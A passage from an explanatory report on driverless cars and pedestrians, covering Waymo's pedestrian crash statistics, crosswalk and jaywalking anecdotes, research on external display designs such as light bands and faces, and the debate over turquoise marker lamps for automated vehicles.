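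Those judgements rest on descriptions that the companies write themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared a language model's reading of the descriptions with the coded fields in the same reports. The fields recorded an injury in 241 crashes, but the model judged 18 of these not worth reporting to the police because the description never mentioned the injury. The points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of these from the text. Human readers may do better, especially if they check the coded fields, but an omitted injury could mislead them too. Such errors would make the driverless cars look better than they are.

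### Seven injured pedestrians where Waymo expected 93

Waymo's own researchers studied 56.7 million miles of driverless travel in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

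Through June 2026, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles and seven crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same places, so its cars had 93% fewer. It also reports nine crashes in which a cyclist was hurt, compared with an estimated 65 for human drivers.

Seven is a small number, but chance alone cannot explain the gap. The number of crashes could easily have been anywhere from three to 14 by chance, and even 14 would be 85% fewer than 93.

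The 93 deserves more scrutiny than the seven, which outsiders can check against the federal reports. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because a taxi working downtown meets more pedestrians than a car in the suburbs. Both adjustments are reasonable. Together with other differences in method, they give a rate for human drivers of about 0.34 pedestrian crashes per million miles, about four times the 0.08 in the data Teoh's team used.

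At that lower rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271 million miles, so Waymo's seven would be about 70% fewer. This is a rough check, because the two sets of figures cover different years and mixes of cities. But it suggests that the reduction is real and that its size depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with.

Empty cars generally distort injury comparisons because they have no occupants to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison. Jang calculates that about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes comes from cars with no one in them. Empty cars don't distort comparisons of pedestrian crashes, because the person most likely to be hurt is outside the car, whether or not anyone is riding.

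If other drivers often misjudged what a driverless car was about to do, they might run into the back of it more often. Teoh and colleagues found that they rear-ended driverless cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. In Waymo's longer record, front-to-rear crashes with injuries fell by 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. The smaller improvement could mean that some drivers are surprised when the cars brake, or only that any car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

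### Deaths and serious injuries

Teoh's team found no deaths in the federal reports it studied. Waymo's figures through June 2026 combine deaths with serious injuries. They imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, but don't show how many of the victims were pedestrians. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the human rate in the IIHS data, there would be about six fatal crashes of all kinds in 271 million miles, and only some of those would kill pedestrians.

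Some crashes with pedestrians have drawn particular attention. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise did not fully report that crash to the federal regulator, which is another reason to be cautious about records that companies compile themselves.

In the third crash, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting them, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo said its model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the model is right, a human driver would have hit the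 child much harder. Two federal agencies opened investigations.

Neither Teoh and colleagues nor Waymo's safety figures document a pedestrian death or serious injury in which investigators found that either the pedestrian or the car had misjudged what the other would do. This is only weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because the company writing a crash report may know exactly what its car did but has to guess what the pedestrian expected. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were also at least partly blacked out, some of them completely.

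### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's record reflects the performance of the whole system. Its software does not get drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, and these advantages could hide real harm from having no driver to look at. If attentive software alone would have cut the expected 93 pedestrian crashes to four, and confusion over the missing driver caused three more, the total would be the seven that Waymo reports, even though the missing driver had nearly doubled the number. Waymo would report the same total if the software alone had cut crashes to seven and the missing driver made no difference.

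A fairer test would compare the same cars with and without a person in the driving seat. The federal reports contain some of the data, since 25 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes happened outside driverless operation, mostly under supervision. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so outsiders can't compare the two crash rates. Even with mileage for the supervised cars, the comparison would be biased, because safety drivers sometimes take over to avoid a crash. This would make the supervised cars look safer for reasons unrelated to what pedestrians see.

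Pedestrians' own caution may also be improving the figures. The Americans whom Nordhoff's team interviewed most often described being more careful around driverless cars and letting them go first. If many people wait at the kerb until a Waymo has passed, the crash rate falls because they have given up their turn. This would appear as an improvement in injuries per mile, a measure that doesn't include people who were frightened, stepped back or took another route.

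The comparison could also miss some injuries. Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the way police records count vehicles. The comparison would therefore leave out a crash in which a pedestrian hesitated in front of a Waymo and stepped back into the path of a bicycle. It would also leave out one in which a driver lost patience behind a stopped Waymo, pulled around it and hit the person it had stopped for. The human figures omit such crashes too, so the omission would bias the result only if driverless cars cause them more or less often than other cars do.

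### The journalist at the crosswalk

The public hears about near-misses and failures to yield mostly through anecdotes. The best known comes from Geoffrey Fowler, who wrote in *The Washington Post* in December 2024 about a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises his account. Fowler would step onto the crosswalk, look at an approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it would stop. Often it drove straight past, and he recorded more than a dozen such cases in a week.

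Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. He objected that the company was putting its predictions above a law meant to protect him. He noted that a human driver who fails to yield risks a ticket or even jail, while California had no meaningful way to ticket a computer.

This is one man's experience at one crosswalk, and he was looking for the problem. Waymo has had two years since then to change its software. Ionescu's summary doesn't include how many Waymos stopped, or how many human drivers failed to. People often drive past waiting pedestrians too. At the zebra crossing in Munich where Lee's team stood, about a quarter of cars did not slow for the pedestrian.

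Even so, his account shows how a cautious pedestrian and a cautious driverless car can misread each other. Fowler was waiting for the car to slow. Because he was standing still at the edge of the road, the car's software may have predicted that he would let it pass. If so, the car kept going because he was waiting, which gave him more reason to wait. A pedestrian can break this pattern by walking forward, but he risks his life if the car doesn't respond.

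Making eye contact with a human driver might also have helped, as it did in Guéguen's experiment. Fowler looked at the Waymos, but in its reply, as Ionescu reports it, Waymo did not say whether this made any difference.

He also could not tell from the crosswalk whether a Waymo that drove past had predicted that he would wait, as Waymo suggested in its reply, or had failed to detect him, which would be far more alarming.

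Not one of these encounters would appear in the crash statistics, because no car touched him.

### Jumping out to see whether it stops

Some people have the opposite reaction and act as if the cars are certain to stop. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a clip from September 2026 in which a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab. He then runs alongside the car, steps out again, and later appears to make two more attempts, although he stays off the street in the last one. The Cybercab stops every time. A Jeep gets stuck behind it and its driver has to change lanes quickly to get by, so the man is also relying on an uninvolved human driver.

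People were jumping in front of self-driving cars before the Cybercab. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, recalls that Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, had a series of videos of people doing this to Cruise's cars. Herger, who blogs about self-driving cars, concedes that the late hour and alcohol might excuse some of the people.

These are anecdotes, and they reach the public because they are entertaining. Nobody has published how many such tests occur per mile, or compared them with how often people jump in front of ordinary cars. Some of Nordhoff's interviewees admitted to cutting off driverless cars or crossing recklessly in front of them, which suggests that the people in the clips are not unique.

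The missing driver probably encourages them. Someone who jumps out at an ordinary car has to worry that the driver is looking elsewhere, and that an angry driver may get out. An empty car removes the fear of confrontation, and a reputation for always stopping reduces the fear of being hit. But that reputation comes from many uneventful encounters, and it is a poor guide to what happens when someone jumps out within the car's braking distance, which software cannot shorten.

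Riders also have reason to worry. In a post quoted by Carscoops, an investor called the car's inability to evade someone who means to harm its passengers a likely design flaw. A human driver can reverse or drive around a threatening person, but if a driverless car waits for as long as someone stands in front of it, anyone on the street can hold its passengers in place.

### Three taxis on a narrow street

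The October 2026 jam between a Waymo, a Zoox shuttle and a Cybercab in Austin is also an anecdote. Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) includes a video of the jam and says that amused pedestrians filmed it. According to 快科技, the Waymo and the Zoox had met head-on, and the Cybercab got caught up in the jam. Neither account gives the length of the jam or an explanation from any of the companies.

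Austin was a likely place for this because, according to 快科技, it is the only city in the world where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all run driverless taxis. Waymo has charged for rides there since March 2025 and has about 250 cars, Zoox arrived in March 2026, and Tesla opened the Cybercab to the public on 4 September. Each company's software works independently and cannot coordinate with the others.

Eye contact is therefore only part of what was missing. When neither car has a driver, a shared radio message indicating which one should back up would work better than any replacement for a face. Driver cues matter more when a driverless car and a human-driven car block each other. The human driver can still wave, but can't tell whether the wave has any effect and may find it quicker to reverse.

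A second jam followed within about ten days. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and another Waymo. A courteous wave would not have prevented this driving mistake, but a driver who realised it might have backed out sooner.

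## Can lights, text or artificial eyes replace the driver's cues?

Google filed the first known patent for a substitute for the driver's cues in 2013. Tran and colleagues describe its method as detecting a pedestrian, deciding what to do and notifying the pedestrian. Carmakers and researchers have since proposed many external interfaces, from strips of light to animated faces. People who encounter these interfaces in experiments usually say they feel safer. There is much less evidence that the interfaces change how people cross real streets, where few of the designs have been used.

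### Five kinds of device

Tran's team sorted the 620 publications in their review by the devices studied. The table lists the five most common kinds of device and the driver cue that each comes closest to replacing.

| Device | Typical design | Driver cue it could replace | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | A cyan strip on the bumper that pulses as the car slows | A nod that means "I'll stop" | 163 |
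| Displays | The words "giving way", or a walking figure | A wave | 153 |
| Eyes and faces | Eyes that turn towards the pedestrian, then a smile | Head direction, gaze and eye contact | 47 |
| Sounds | A recorded voice: "I'm stopped" | A driver calling out of the window | 44 |
| Projections | A zebra crossing or a stopping line cast onto the road | A wave to go ahead | 37 |

The count for lights includes marker lamps, which show only that an automated driving system is engaged. A light band needs no translation, but people have to learn what its pulses mean. De Winter and Dodou mention experiments in which people mistook the lights for sensors.

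Anyone who knows the language can understand text the first time they see it, but reading takes attention that a pedestrian may need for the traffic. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and De Winter (2022) found in *Crowdsourced assessment of 227 text-based eHMIs for a crossing scenario* that Spanish speakers considered Spanish messages more compelling than English ones. The researchers also advise designers to avoid some wordings because people responded to them slowly or very differently from one another.

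Sound is the only one of the five that could help a blind pedestrian, but she may not hear it over traffic. If every car used sound, she would also struggle to tell which car's signal was meant for her. A United Nations regulation on vehicle lamps limits projections to white symbols.

Artificial eyes and faces copy the driver's cues most directly. Jaguar Land Rover has shown a concept with virtual eyes, and the engineering company Semcon designed a car that smiles when it yields. Software turns the virtual eyes towards a pedestrian when the car's cameras detect her, so she can tell that the car has detected her before it starts to brake.

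Many people say they want this information, but they may not like the devices that provide it. Xu and colleagues showed videos of six designs to six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six specialists, who ranked the designs. A plain light band came first, narrowly ahead of text and symbols, and a smile on the bumper came fifth. A small cyan square in the windscreen, which pointed at the pedestrian and followed her across the road, came last. It was the design most like a driver's gaze, and the group rated it the hardest to understand. A video study with twelve people can't settle the question, but it suggests that the most human-like signal may not be the clearest.

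### Describing the car or instructing the pedestrian

A device can describe what the car is doing ("I am stopping") or instruct the pedestrian ("cross now"). Suppose a driverless car stops in the near lane of a two-lane road and displays "WALK" to a woman waiting to cross. The advice is sound only for the near lane, because a van in the far lane may not stop. A man 20 metres along the pavement can also read the word and may step out in front of a different car.

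For these reasons, human-factors experts and a 2018 report from the International Organization for Standardization advise against giving pedestrians instructions, according to De Winter and Dodou. Xu's focus groups agreed, and also worried about who would be liable. One participant said that "the choice has to be down to the pedestrian".

People understand instructions such as "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" quickly and with little confusion. De Winter and Dodou note that pedestrian traffic lights already give such instructions. But a traffic light can safely show a walking figure because the same system holds the traffic at red, and a single car can't stop the traffic in other lanes.

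It can be hard to tell whether a car's display is a description or an instruction. People shown the word "GO" or a red lamp on a car have disagreed about whether it was addressed to them or described what the car was about to do. Xu's team decided to avoid instructive symbols, yet one display in their later experiment showed a standing figure while the car slowed and a walking figure once it had stopped. Most people know those figures from traffic lights, where they are instructions. Participants ranked this display equal to plain text, but some may have liked it because it seemed to tell them when to go.

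### What 620 publications agree on

Tran's team compared the conclusions of 55 publications in their review that are themselves reviews or classifications. These broadly agree that pedestrians and automated vehicles need to interact in some way, that a car's movement remains a highly effective cue, and that any added message should be simple and describe the car. Their agreement on the need for interaction means little, because braking also counts as interaction.

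Researchers disagree about whether cars need external interfaces at all, whether light, text or sound works best, and whether people would rather know what a car intends or that it has detected them. The best colour for the lights is also unsettled. Designers often choose cyan because it is neutral, unlike red or green, but some shades of it look green.

Most of this research concerns pedestrians, who appear in 424 of the publications, compared with 73 for drivers and 51 for cyclists. Only 43 deal with several pedestrians or vehicles at once, and 14 with malfunctions, misleading signals and people trusting a display too much. Ten cover places where automated vehicles were already running or being tested on the road. Researchers therefore know most about encounters between one pedestrian and one car that works properly.

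Tran's team describe the route from idea to street as a funnel. Researchers and carmakers try almost everything, companies put a few simple designs on the road, and regulators write rules for even fewer, mostly about lights and colours. They found 29 concepts for passenger cars and counted 10 deployments. The deployments they describe come from seven companies, and only four (Waymo, Zoox, Navya and Drive.ai) used lights or screens to communicate with people outside the vehicle.

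The team see this narrowing as healthy because it keeps the designs robust enough for everyday use. But a design can also survive because it is cheap or fits existing rules on vehicle lamps, so its use on the road doesn't show that it helps people cross.

### A car with a face in Nottingham

Researchers at the University of Nottingham tested displays on pedestrians who did not know they were in an experiment. They hid the driver of a Nissan Leaf in a seat costume and drove around the campus, over three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing place. A second researcher, who could pass for a passenger, sat in the back and operated the displays by hand. *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023) reported how 520 pedestrians behaved. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) added a survey of 64 people who had encountered the car.

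The most human-like display was a face on an LED panel on the bonnet. Its eyes moved from side to side until the researcher saw someone waiting, then stopped on that person's side of the road. The face smiled and a speech bubble appeared with the words "I am giving way".

Another display used the same panel to show a picture of a car and the words "giving way". The third used only a strip of lights above the windscreen, on which a moving patch, meant to suggest an eye, narrowed and blinked. According to the 2023 paper, it blinked "I, AV" in Morse code, which few pedestrians would probably have understood. None of the displays invited people to cross. This follows Britain's Highway Code, which tells drivers not to wave, flash their lights or use the horn to invite pedestrians across.

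| Display | Pedestrians | Average time to cross | Average look at the car | Pedestrians who gestured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and text | 276 | 8.5 s | 2.9 s | 9.1% |
| Car picture and text | 71 | 8.0 s | 2.3 s | 18.3% |
| Eye-like light strip | 74 | not given | 1.9 s | 21.6% |
| None | 99 | 7.6 s | 1.9 s | 9.1% |

The car gave way to everyone, and all but four people crossed in front of it rather than behind it, whatever it displayed. Those who saw the face took 0.9 seconds longer to cross than those who saw no display, a significant difference. Large and colleagues attribute this to curiosity rather than confusion, which is probably right, since some people paused to take photographs. Even so, a display that people enjoy looking at can keep them in the road longer.

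In all, 63 people (12%) gestured at the car, 47 of them apparently to say thank you. The researchers take this as support for human-like displays, but people gestured just as often when the car had no display as when it had a face, so the face doesn't seem to have prompted the gestures. Some people may also have thought they were thanking a driver. *Ghost Busting*, an early report on the trial by Large, Hallewell and colleagues, states that over 80% of those surveyed believed the car was driving itself. But in the 2025 paper's breakdown, only 33 of the 64 answered "yes", and 20 were not sure.

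The survey suggests that the displays had little influence. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 said they noticed the display before they decided, and 10 said it influenced them. Asked what had mattered most, 25 people named the car's speed, 18 its distance and 10 the display. But if the 10 who were influenced were all among the 17 who noticed the display in time, it influenced more than half of the people who had a chance to use it.

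Fifteen of the 23 people who answered about the face found its message clear, and so did 14 of the 23 who answered about the car picture, but 15 of the 18 who answered about the light strip found it unclear. The face and the car picture both came with the words "giving way", and the strip did not, so the words may be the main reason their messages were clearer. The strip was also in a less conspicuous place. More people said they trusted the car picture (16 of 23) than the face (12 of 23), but these groups are too small to show that the difference is real.

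### Two experiments on virtual streets

Xu's team followed their focus groups with a virtual-reality experiment in which 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing, each crossed a two-lane street 16 times. One automated car in a stream of ordinary cars stopped for them. Depending on the trial, it had no active display, a light band that pulsed as it slowed, or the light band with text or a figure. In half the trials, it also played a spoken message.

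Without a visual display, people stepped into the road an average of 7.1 seconds after the car began to slow. The light band cut this to 6.4 seconds, and adding text or a figure cut it to about 6. On a scale from −3 to 3, people's average rating of how safe they felt rose from 0.3 with no visual display to 1.3 with the light band and about 2 with text or a figure. Speech also improved the ratings, but it did not make people set off significantly sooner.

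The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants seem to have gained most from the figure. With no visual display, their average safety rating was −0.1, compared with 0.6 for hearing participants. With the figure, both groups averaged about 2. The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were also 20 years older on average, so age could explain some of the difference.

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) put 40 people aged 21 to 30 on virtual streets as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. The automated cars had either no display or a cyan light band on all four sides. With the light band, people in every role felt safer, trusted the cars more and found the task less demanding. The researchers conclude that one design can serve all three kinds of road user.

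People's movements give less support for that conclusion. With the light band, drivers entered a junction 1.3 seconds sooner, but cyclists entered theirs 1.4 seconds later, and there was no significant difference in when pedestrians stepped out. The drivers were in a deadlock because priority rules required each of three cars to wait for another, so a signal that one of them would yield was very useful. The cyclists already had priority over automated cars turning across their path. In some of these trials, they looked at the cars more when the light band was in use, which may have slowed them.

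Timing may explain why pedestrians responded in Xu's experiment and not in Colley's. Xu's display came on while the car was slowing, whereas Colley's light band seems to have blinked only after the car had stopped. Some participants complained that it came too late. Colley and colleagues recommend showing a signal three to five seconds before the car arrives.

They told participants, in instructions printed in their appendix, that the light strip would blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross". The results therefore apply to people who already know what the signal means, although the researchers describe their study as a test of whether people understand the light without an explanation.

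In both experiments, the automated car that mattered always yielded, so anyone who trusted its display was right every time.

### Are displays worth having?

De Winter and Dodou give three arguments against external interfaces. Pedestrians already rely on a car's movement, designers can't agree on a standard, and displays may distract people, confuse them or make them too trusting. They also give five arguments in favour. A display can announce what a car is about to do, people like them, and they can show other things, such as whether the car has detected someone. The other two arguments are that eye contact matters in traffic and a driverless car lacks it, and that many crashes begin with somebody misreading a vehicle.

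People's preference for displays in experiments is weak evidence that displays help, because participants lose nothing by having an extra light. The lack of a standard for displays may be temporary. Tran's team point out that turn signals and brake lights began as optional additions to hand signals.

Pedestrians gain little from a light that comes on only when a car is already visibly braking. But the software plans a stop before the car brakes, so a display could show that the car will stop before it visibly slows. In an experiment by De Clercq and others, which De Winter and Dodou describe, people watched virtual cars that either stopped or drove on, and held a button while they felt safe to cross. They judged better with every display tested than with no display.

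A display could also warn people that a stationary car is about to set off, which they can't yet tell from its movement. The researchers changed the Nottingham car's display before it drove away, but only after everyone had crossed, so nobody needed the warning.

Early announcements can be wrong. De Winter and Dodou describe another experiment, by Kaleefathullah and others, in which people on a virtual street met a series of automated cars with a light strip that signalled a stop. At the 19th encounter the strip lit up but the car kept going. Many people stepped into the road anyway, and the virtual car hit some of them. The same could happen on a real street if a car failed to detect one pedestrian but was going to stop for another further on.

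Many people in this experiment did not check how the car was moving, although they could have. A manufacturer could reduce such errors by lighting the strip only once the car is braking hard enough to stop in time, but pedestrians would then lose much of the early notice that made the signal useful. How early a signal can safely come on depends on how often the software changes its plans, which experiments with perfectly reliable cars can't show.

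A message that accurately describes what the car is doing can still mislead someone it isn't meant for. A car may display "giving way" for a man on its left, and a cyclist on its right may read it and ride out. Designers have tried to solve this by directing the message at one person, and the Nottingham displays did so by indicating a side of the road. Xu and colleagues cite a comparison in which people preferred a projection on the road when a car faced several pedestrians. A message sent to each pedestrian's phone or glasses would be more precise, but it would reach only people who have the device.

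Large and colleagues reply that critics seldom fault human drivers for the same limitation, though drivers can't make eye contact with several pedestrians at once either. This is fair, but a driver looks at a small area, whereas anyone in front of the car can read a bright panel. The problem also grows with the number of cars. A pedestrian facing three driverless cars might have to read three displays, perhaps in different designs, while watching how the cars move.

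Results from virtual reality are also a poor guide to busy streets. Tran's team cite a review by Rouchitsas and Alm, which found that virtual-reality experiments tend to show clear benefits, while tests with real vehicles have more mixed results. De Winter and Dodou mention a study in real traffic by Cefkin and others in which pedestrians often failed to notice the display. In another, by Shutko and others, pedestrians glanced at the car no more often when it had a display. People wearing a headset have little else to look at and usually know that the experiment is about the car.

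Supporters can answer that people learn new signals after a few encounters, and that those who had never seen such a display had no reason to look for one. But people might also pay less attention to a smiling car once the novelty wears off. Only a long trial with the same pedestrians could show which effect is stronger.

### What driverless taxis show

Displays were common on American test cars in the late 2010s. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) described a screen that blinked in different ways above the windscreen of Ford's cars, and LED panels with English text on Drive.ai's taxis in Dallas. The industry had no standard for such signals and had not agreed that cars would have to signal.

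The taxis that have since gone on the road display much less than the concept cars did. Tran's team say Zoox's vehicles use coloured lights and ordinary indicators. The public has seen artificial eyes mainly on delivery robots, such as those from Kiwibot and Serve Robotics.

In China, Baidu and Pony.ai communicate mainly through how their cars move, and Tran's team found no public record of either company using displays widely. WeRide uses an ordinary horn, in keeping with local habits. The team searched for publications in English and warns that Chinese services are poorly documented, so it may have missed some displays. Displays may not become more common soon, because China has proposed a ban on faces and text in lamps. Thousands of Chinese taxis show that a company can run a driverless service without displays, but not whether displays would make the cars easier for pedestrians to read.

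Waymo first tried to replace the driver's cues with the way its cars move. In a post on cyclists, Waymo (2021) acknowledged that its cars can't nod, wave or make eye contact, and described building subtle cues into their driving, such as passing cyclists with more room. Its cars already had a dome of LEDs on the roof, introduced in 2020 to help riders find their taxi.

In 2023 Waymo started using the dome to show messages to other road users. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two of them. Moving grey and white rectangles mean the car is yielding to pedestrians, and a yellow figure means someone is crossing. The figure could help a driver waiting behind who can't see why the taxi has stopped. Waymo (2024) calls the icons easy to interpret. That may be true of the yellow figure, but people probably have to learn what the rectangles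 mean, as they do with a light band.

Both messages describe the car or the crossing and leave the decision to the pedestrian, as most specialists advise. But neither gives her any information when a car is not going to yield. Geoffrey Fowler, for example, would not have learned from them why Waymos drove past him at his crosswalk in San Francisco.

Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) points out that a human taxi driver can remind passengers to look out for cyclists before they open a door. A driverless taxi has to do this with alerts inside the car. Waymo says its cars also show approaching cyclists a visual cue that a door may soon open. The car is standing still at that moment, so its movement can't warn them, and without the cue they might get no warning until the door moved.

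## Should driverless cars be marked as driverless?

A marker lamp shows only that an automated driving system is engaged, so it is much simpler than a display that announces a stop. The idea is older than any driverless taxi service. While Nevada was developing rules for automated driving in 2011, people there debated whether the cars should have a special outside light. Smith recalls that Bruce Breslow, who ran the state's motor vehicle department, called the light the "Bresbulb". Some cars now carry such lamps, but regulators haven't settled the rules for them, and specialists disagree about whether other road users need to know that a car is driving itself.

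### The argument for marking

The argument has three premises:

1. People act differently depending on who they think is driving.
2. They often cannot see who is driving.
3. A mistaken belief about it can harm them.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. In the Leeds virtual-reality experiment, people who thought the cars were automated set off slightly later, but the "self-driving" sign in Rodríguez Palmeiro's experiment had no significant effect on the gaps pedestrians accepted. Still, a pedestrian can act on a belief about the driver without changing the gap she accepts. For example, if she steps out because the man behind the wheel nodded, she is assuming that he is driving.

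The second premise has the best support. AlAdawy's photographs showed how often people can't see whether a car has a driver, even from 10 metres away. Even with a perfect view, they couldn't tell whether a Level 3 car is driving itself, because someone sits in the driving seat either way.

The third premise is in tension with the second. A pedestrian who can't see into the car can't mistake a passenger's smile for permission to cross. She can usually see a face only when the car is close and either slow or stopped. A mark would then help her know to ignore the person inside and watch the car. It could also keep her from waiting needlessly when the person at the wheel is looking at a phone. These benefits are plausible, but the crash records of driverless taxis contain no documented case of a serious injury to a pedestrian who misread someone inside the car.

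A Japanese proposal to the United Nations, UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), supports marker lamps because they would improve social acceptance, help with traffic management and enforcement, and let emergency vehicles pass smoothly. A police officer who sees someone watching a film at the wheel often can't tell from outside whether that person is breaking the law. For Level 3 cars, enforcement is probably a stronger reason for marking than pedestrian safety, since it doesn't depend on how people cross the road.

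### What the public and the experts want

*Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) reports that 86% of 4,860 people surveyed in Britain in late 2021 agreed with the statement "It must be clear to other road users if a ...". A blog post by the mapping company HERE, *debate worth having should automated vehicles hide in plain sight*, gives the figure as 87%, with 4% disagreeing. In the team's American survey of 1,890 people, 78% agreed.

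Tennant and colleagues also put the statement to 80 people they loosely call experts, and only 46% agreed. In their report on the British public, they say 61% of the experts rejected the statement, which is impossible if 46% agreed. HERE puts the share who disagreed at almost a third.

The 80 experts were a convenience sample. The researchers invited 48 directly and found 32 through Reddit forums. Nearly 90% were men, and 37 worked on developing the technology. Even a random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The 40-point gap between the experts and the British public is too wide to be due to chance, but the experts' 46% is a poor estimate of the whole profession's view.

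The figure for the public also has limits. The statement is about clarity, which a company's paintwork or roof sensors might provide, so agreeing with it is not the same as asking for a lamp. It also mentions no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with statements that seem to have none. The respondents came from online panels, and few of them can have encountered a driverless car by 2021.

Respondents had a reason to want to know which cars were self-driving. When asked to imagine crossing a suburban road with light traffic, 62% said they would be more comfortable dealing with human-driven vehicles, and 25% with self-driving ones. Yet 86% also wanted self-driving vehicles to follow exactly the same rules as everyone else. Tennant and colleagues conclude that people want the cars to blend in while remaining identifiable. Those wishes are compatible only if a mark informs people without leading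 them to treat the cars differently.

### Would people take advantage of a marked car?

Most of the experts in the survey expected drivers to cut in front of a car that they know will brake for them, and pedestrians to step out to see whether it stops. But the statements they judged were about vehicles "programmed to drive cautiously" and didn't mention marking.

The one claim from real traffic comes from the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute. In July 2026 it said that other drivers were more likely to cut in front of cars with blue driver-assistance lights or follow them too closely, according to *“小蓝灯”乱象被规范 智驾ADS标志灯迎来新国标* (2026) from the Chinese news site 界面新闻, which gives no figures. Even if the institute is right, the light may not be the cause. A car on driver assistance usually keeps a steady gap behind the vehicle in front, which makes it easier for other drivers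 to cut in whether or not a light is on. To isolate the light's effect, somebody would have to drive the same car along the same roads with the light on and off.

Rodríguez Palmeiro's sign experiment can't rule out bullying of driverless cars, because pedestrians on a closed road had nothing to gain from holding up the car. In a traffic jam, a driver who pushes in front of a driverless car gains a place in the queue. Marking a car as driverless could therefore leave pedestrians' ordinary crossing behaviour unchanged and still attract drivers who want to push in.

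Hiding that a car is driverless would protect only cars that people don't already recognise. The people in Nordhoff's interviews who took advantage of driverless cars recognised them without a marker lamp. A Waymo already stands out because of its sensors and roof dome, so a lamp would add little. It would make much more difference on a privately owned Level 3 car that looks like any other saloon, and its owner might well prefer not to advertise that nobody is watching the road.

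### Who should have to adapt?

A second objection, raised in HERE's post, is that labelling a car could imply that other drivers, rather than its manufacturer, are responsible for what happens around it. After a collision, a company might argue that the other driver saw the lamp and should have kept their distance. Learner plates in Britain are a little similar, in that other drivers are expected to be patient when they see them.

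The lamp could equally put responsibility on the company. *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (刘, 2026) quotes Wang Yu, the secretary-general of a Chinese association of productivity centres, who wants a rule that responsibility has shifted when the light is on. He describes the lamp as a notice of responsibility rather than a way to show off a feature. On this view, a court or police officer would not hold the person in the driving seat responsible if the lamp was lit. Which reading applies depends on each country's liability law.

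Others argue on principle that a car that drives well should need no special treatment, and that a car isn't ready for the road if it's safe only when everyone around it has been warned. Some of the experts Tennant and colleagues interviewed insisted that self-driving vehicles should not impose changes on other road users. In the survey, at least 70% of the experts said pedestrians shouldn't have to change their behaviour at crossings to help the vehicles.

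That is a good argument against a mark that means "keep clear", but a weaker one against a mark that means "the person you can see isn't driving". However well the software drives, a pedestrian needs to know that the person nodding at her is a passenger before she can discount the nod.

### How a marker lamp works

The usual colour for the marker lamps is turquoise. Headlamps, brake lamps and indicators already use white, red and amber, and in many countries blue belongs to the emergency services. The lamps come on when the ADS starts driving and go out when it stops driving. Under the drafts that regulators are now considering, nobody could switch them by hand, so an owner couldn't turn them on as an excuse for using a phone, or turn them off to avoid other drivers cutting in front.

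Suppose the woman at the crossing sees a Level 3 car approaching with its turquoise lamps lit and a man reading at the wheel. She can tell from the lamps that he isn't driving, so his reading needn't alarm her, but she can't tell whether the software has detected her or whether the car will yield. The lamps look the same whether the car is about to brake or drive past. If the system hands control to the man at that moment, the lamps go out. He is now driving, so she would be wise to wait until he has looked up.

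According to Smith, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, a UN body, recommends that Level 4 and 5 systems give other road users enough information about their "status and intention". A marker lamp shows only the system's status.

A pedestrian who has learned that a pulsing cyan light band means a car is stopping for them could misread a marker lamp of nearly the same colour on a car that isn't going to stop. The Japanese proposal would reduce this risk by requiring a marker lamp that never flashes and changes brightness only to dim at night.

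SAE International, which defines the levels of automation, also has guidelines for the lamps. *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), also known as J3134, covers their use, performance, installation, activation and switching. SAE first issued it in May 2019 and revised it in December 2025. It is a recommended practice, so carmakers don't have to follow it unless a regulator adopts it. According to Smith, Mercedes adopted turquoise to show when its Level 3 feature is engaged. He also saw lamps of a similar colour on a Level 4 taxi in China, but didn't know whether they went out when a person drove.

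American law leaves some room for such lamps. Smith quotes the federal lighting standard, which bans additional lamps that impair the effectiveness of the required ones. A regulator could, for example, apply that rule to a turquoise lamp placed too close to an indicator.

### The unfinished United Nations draft

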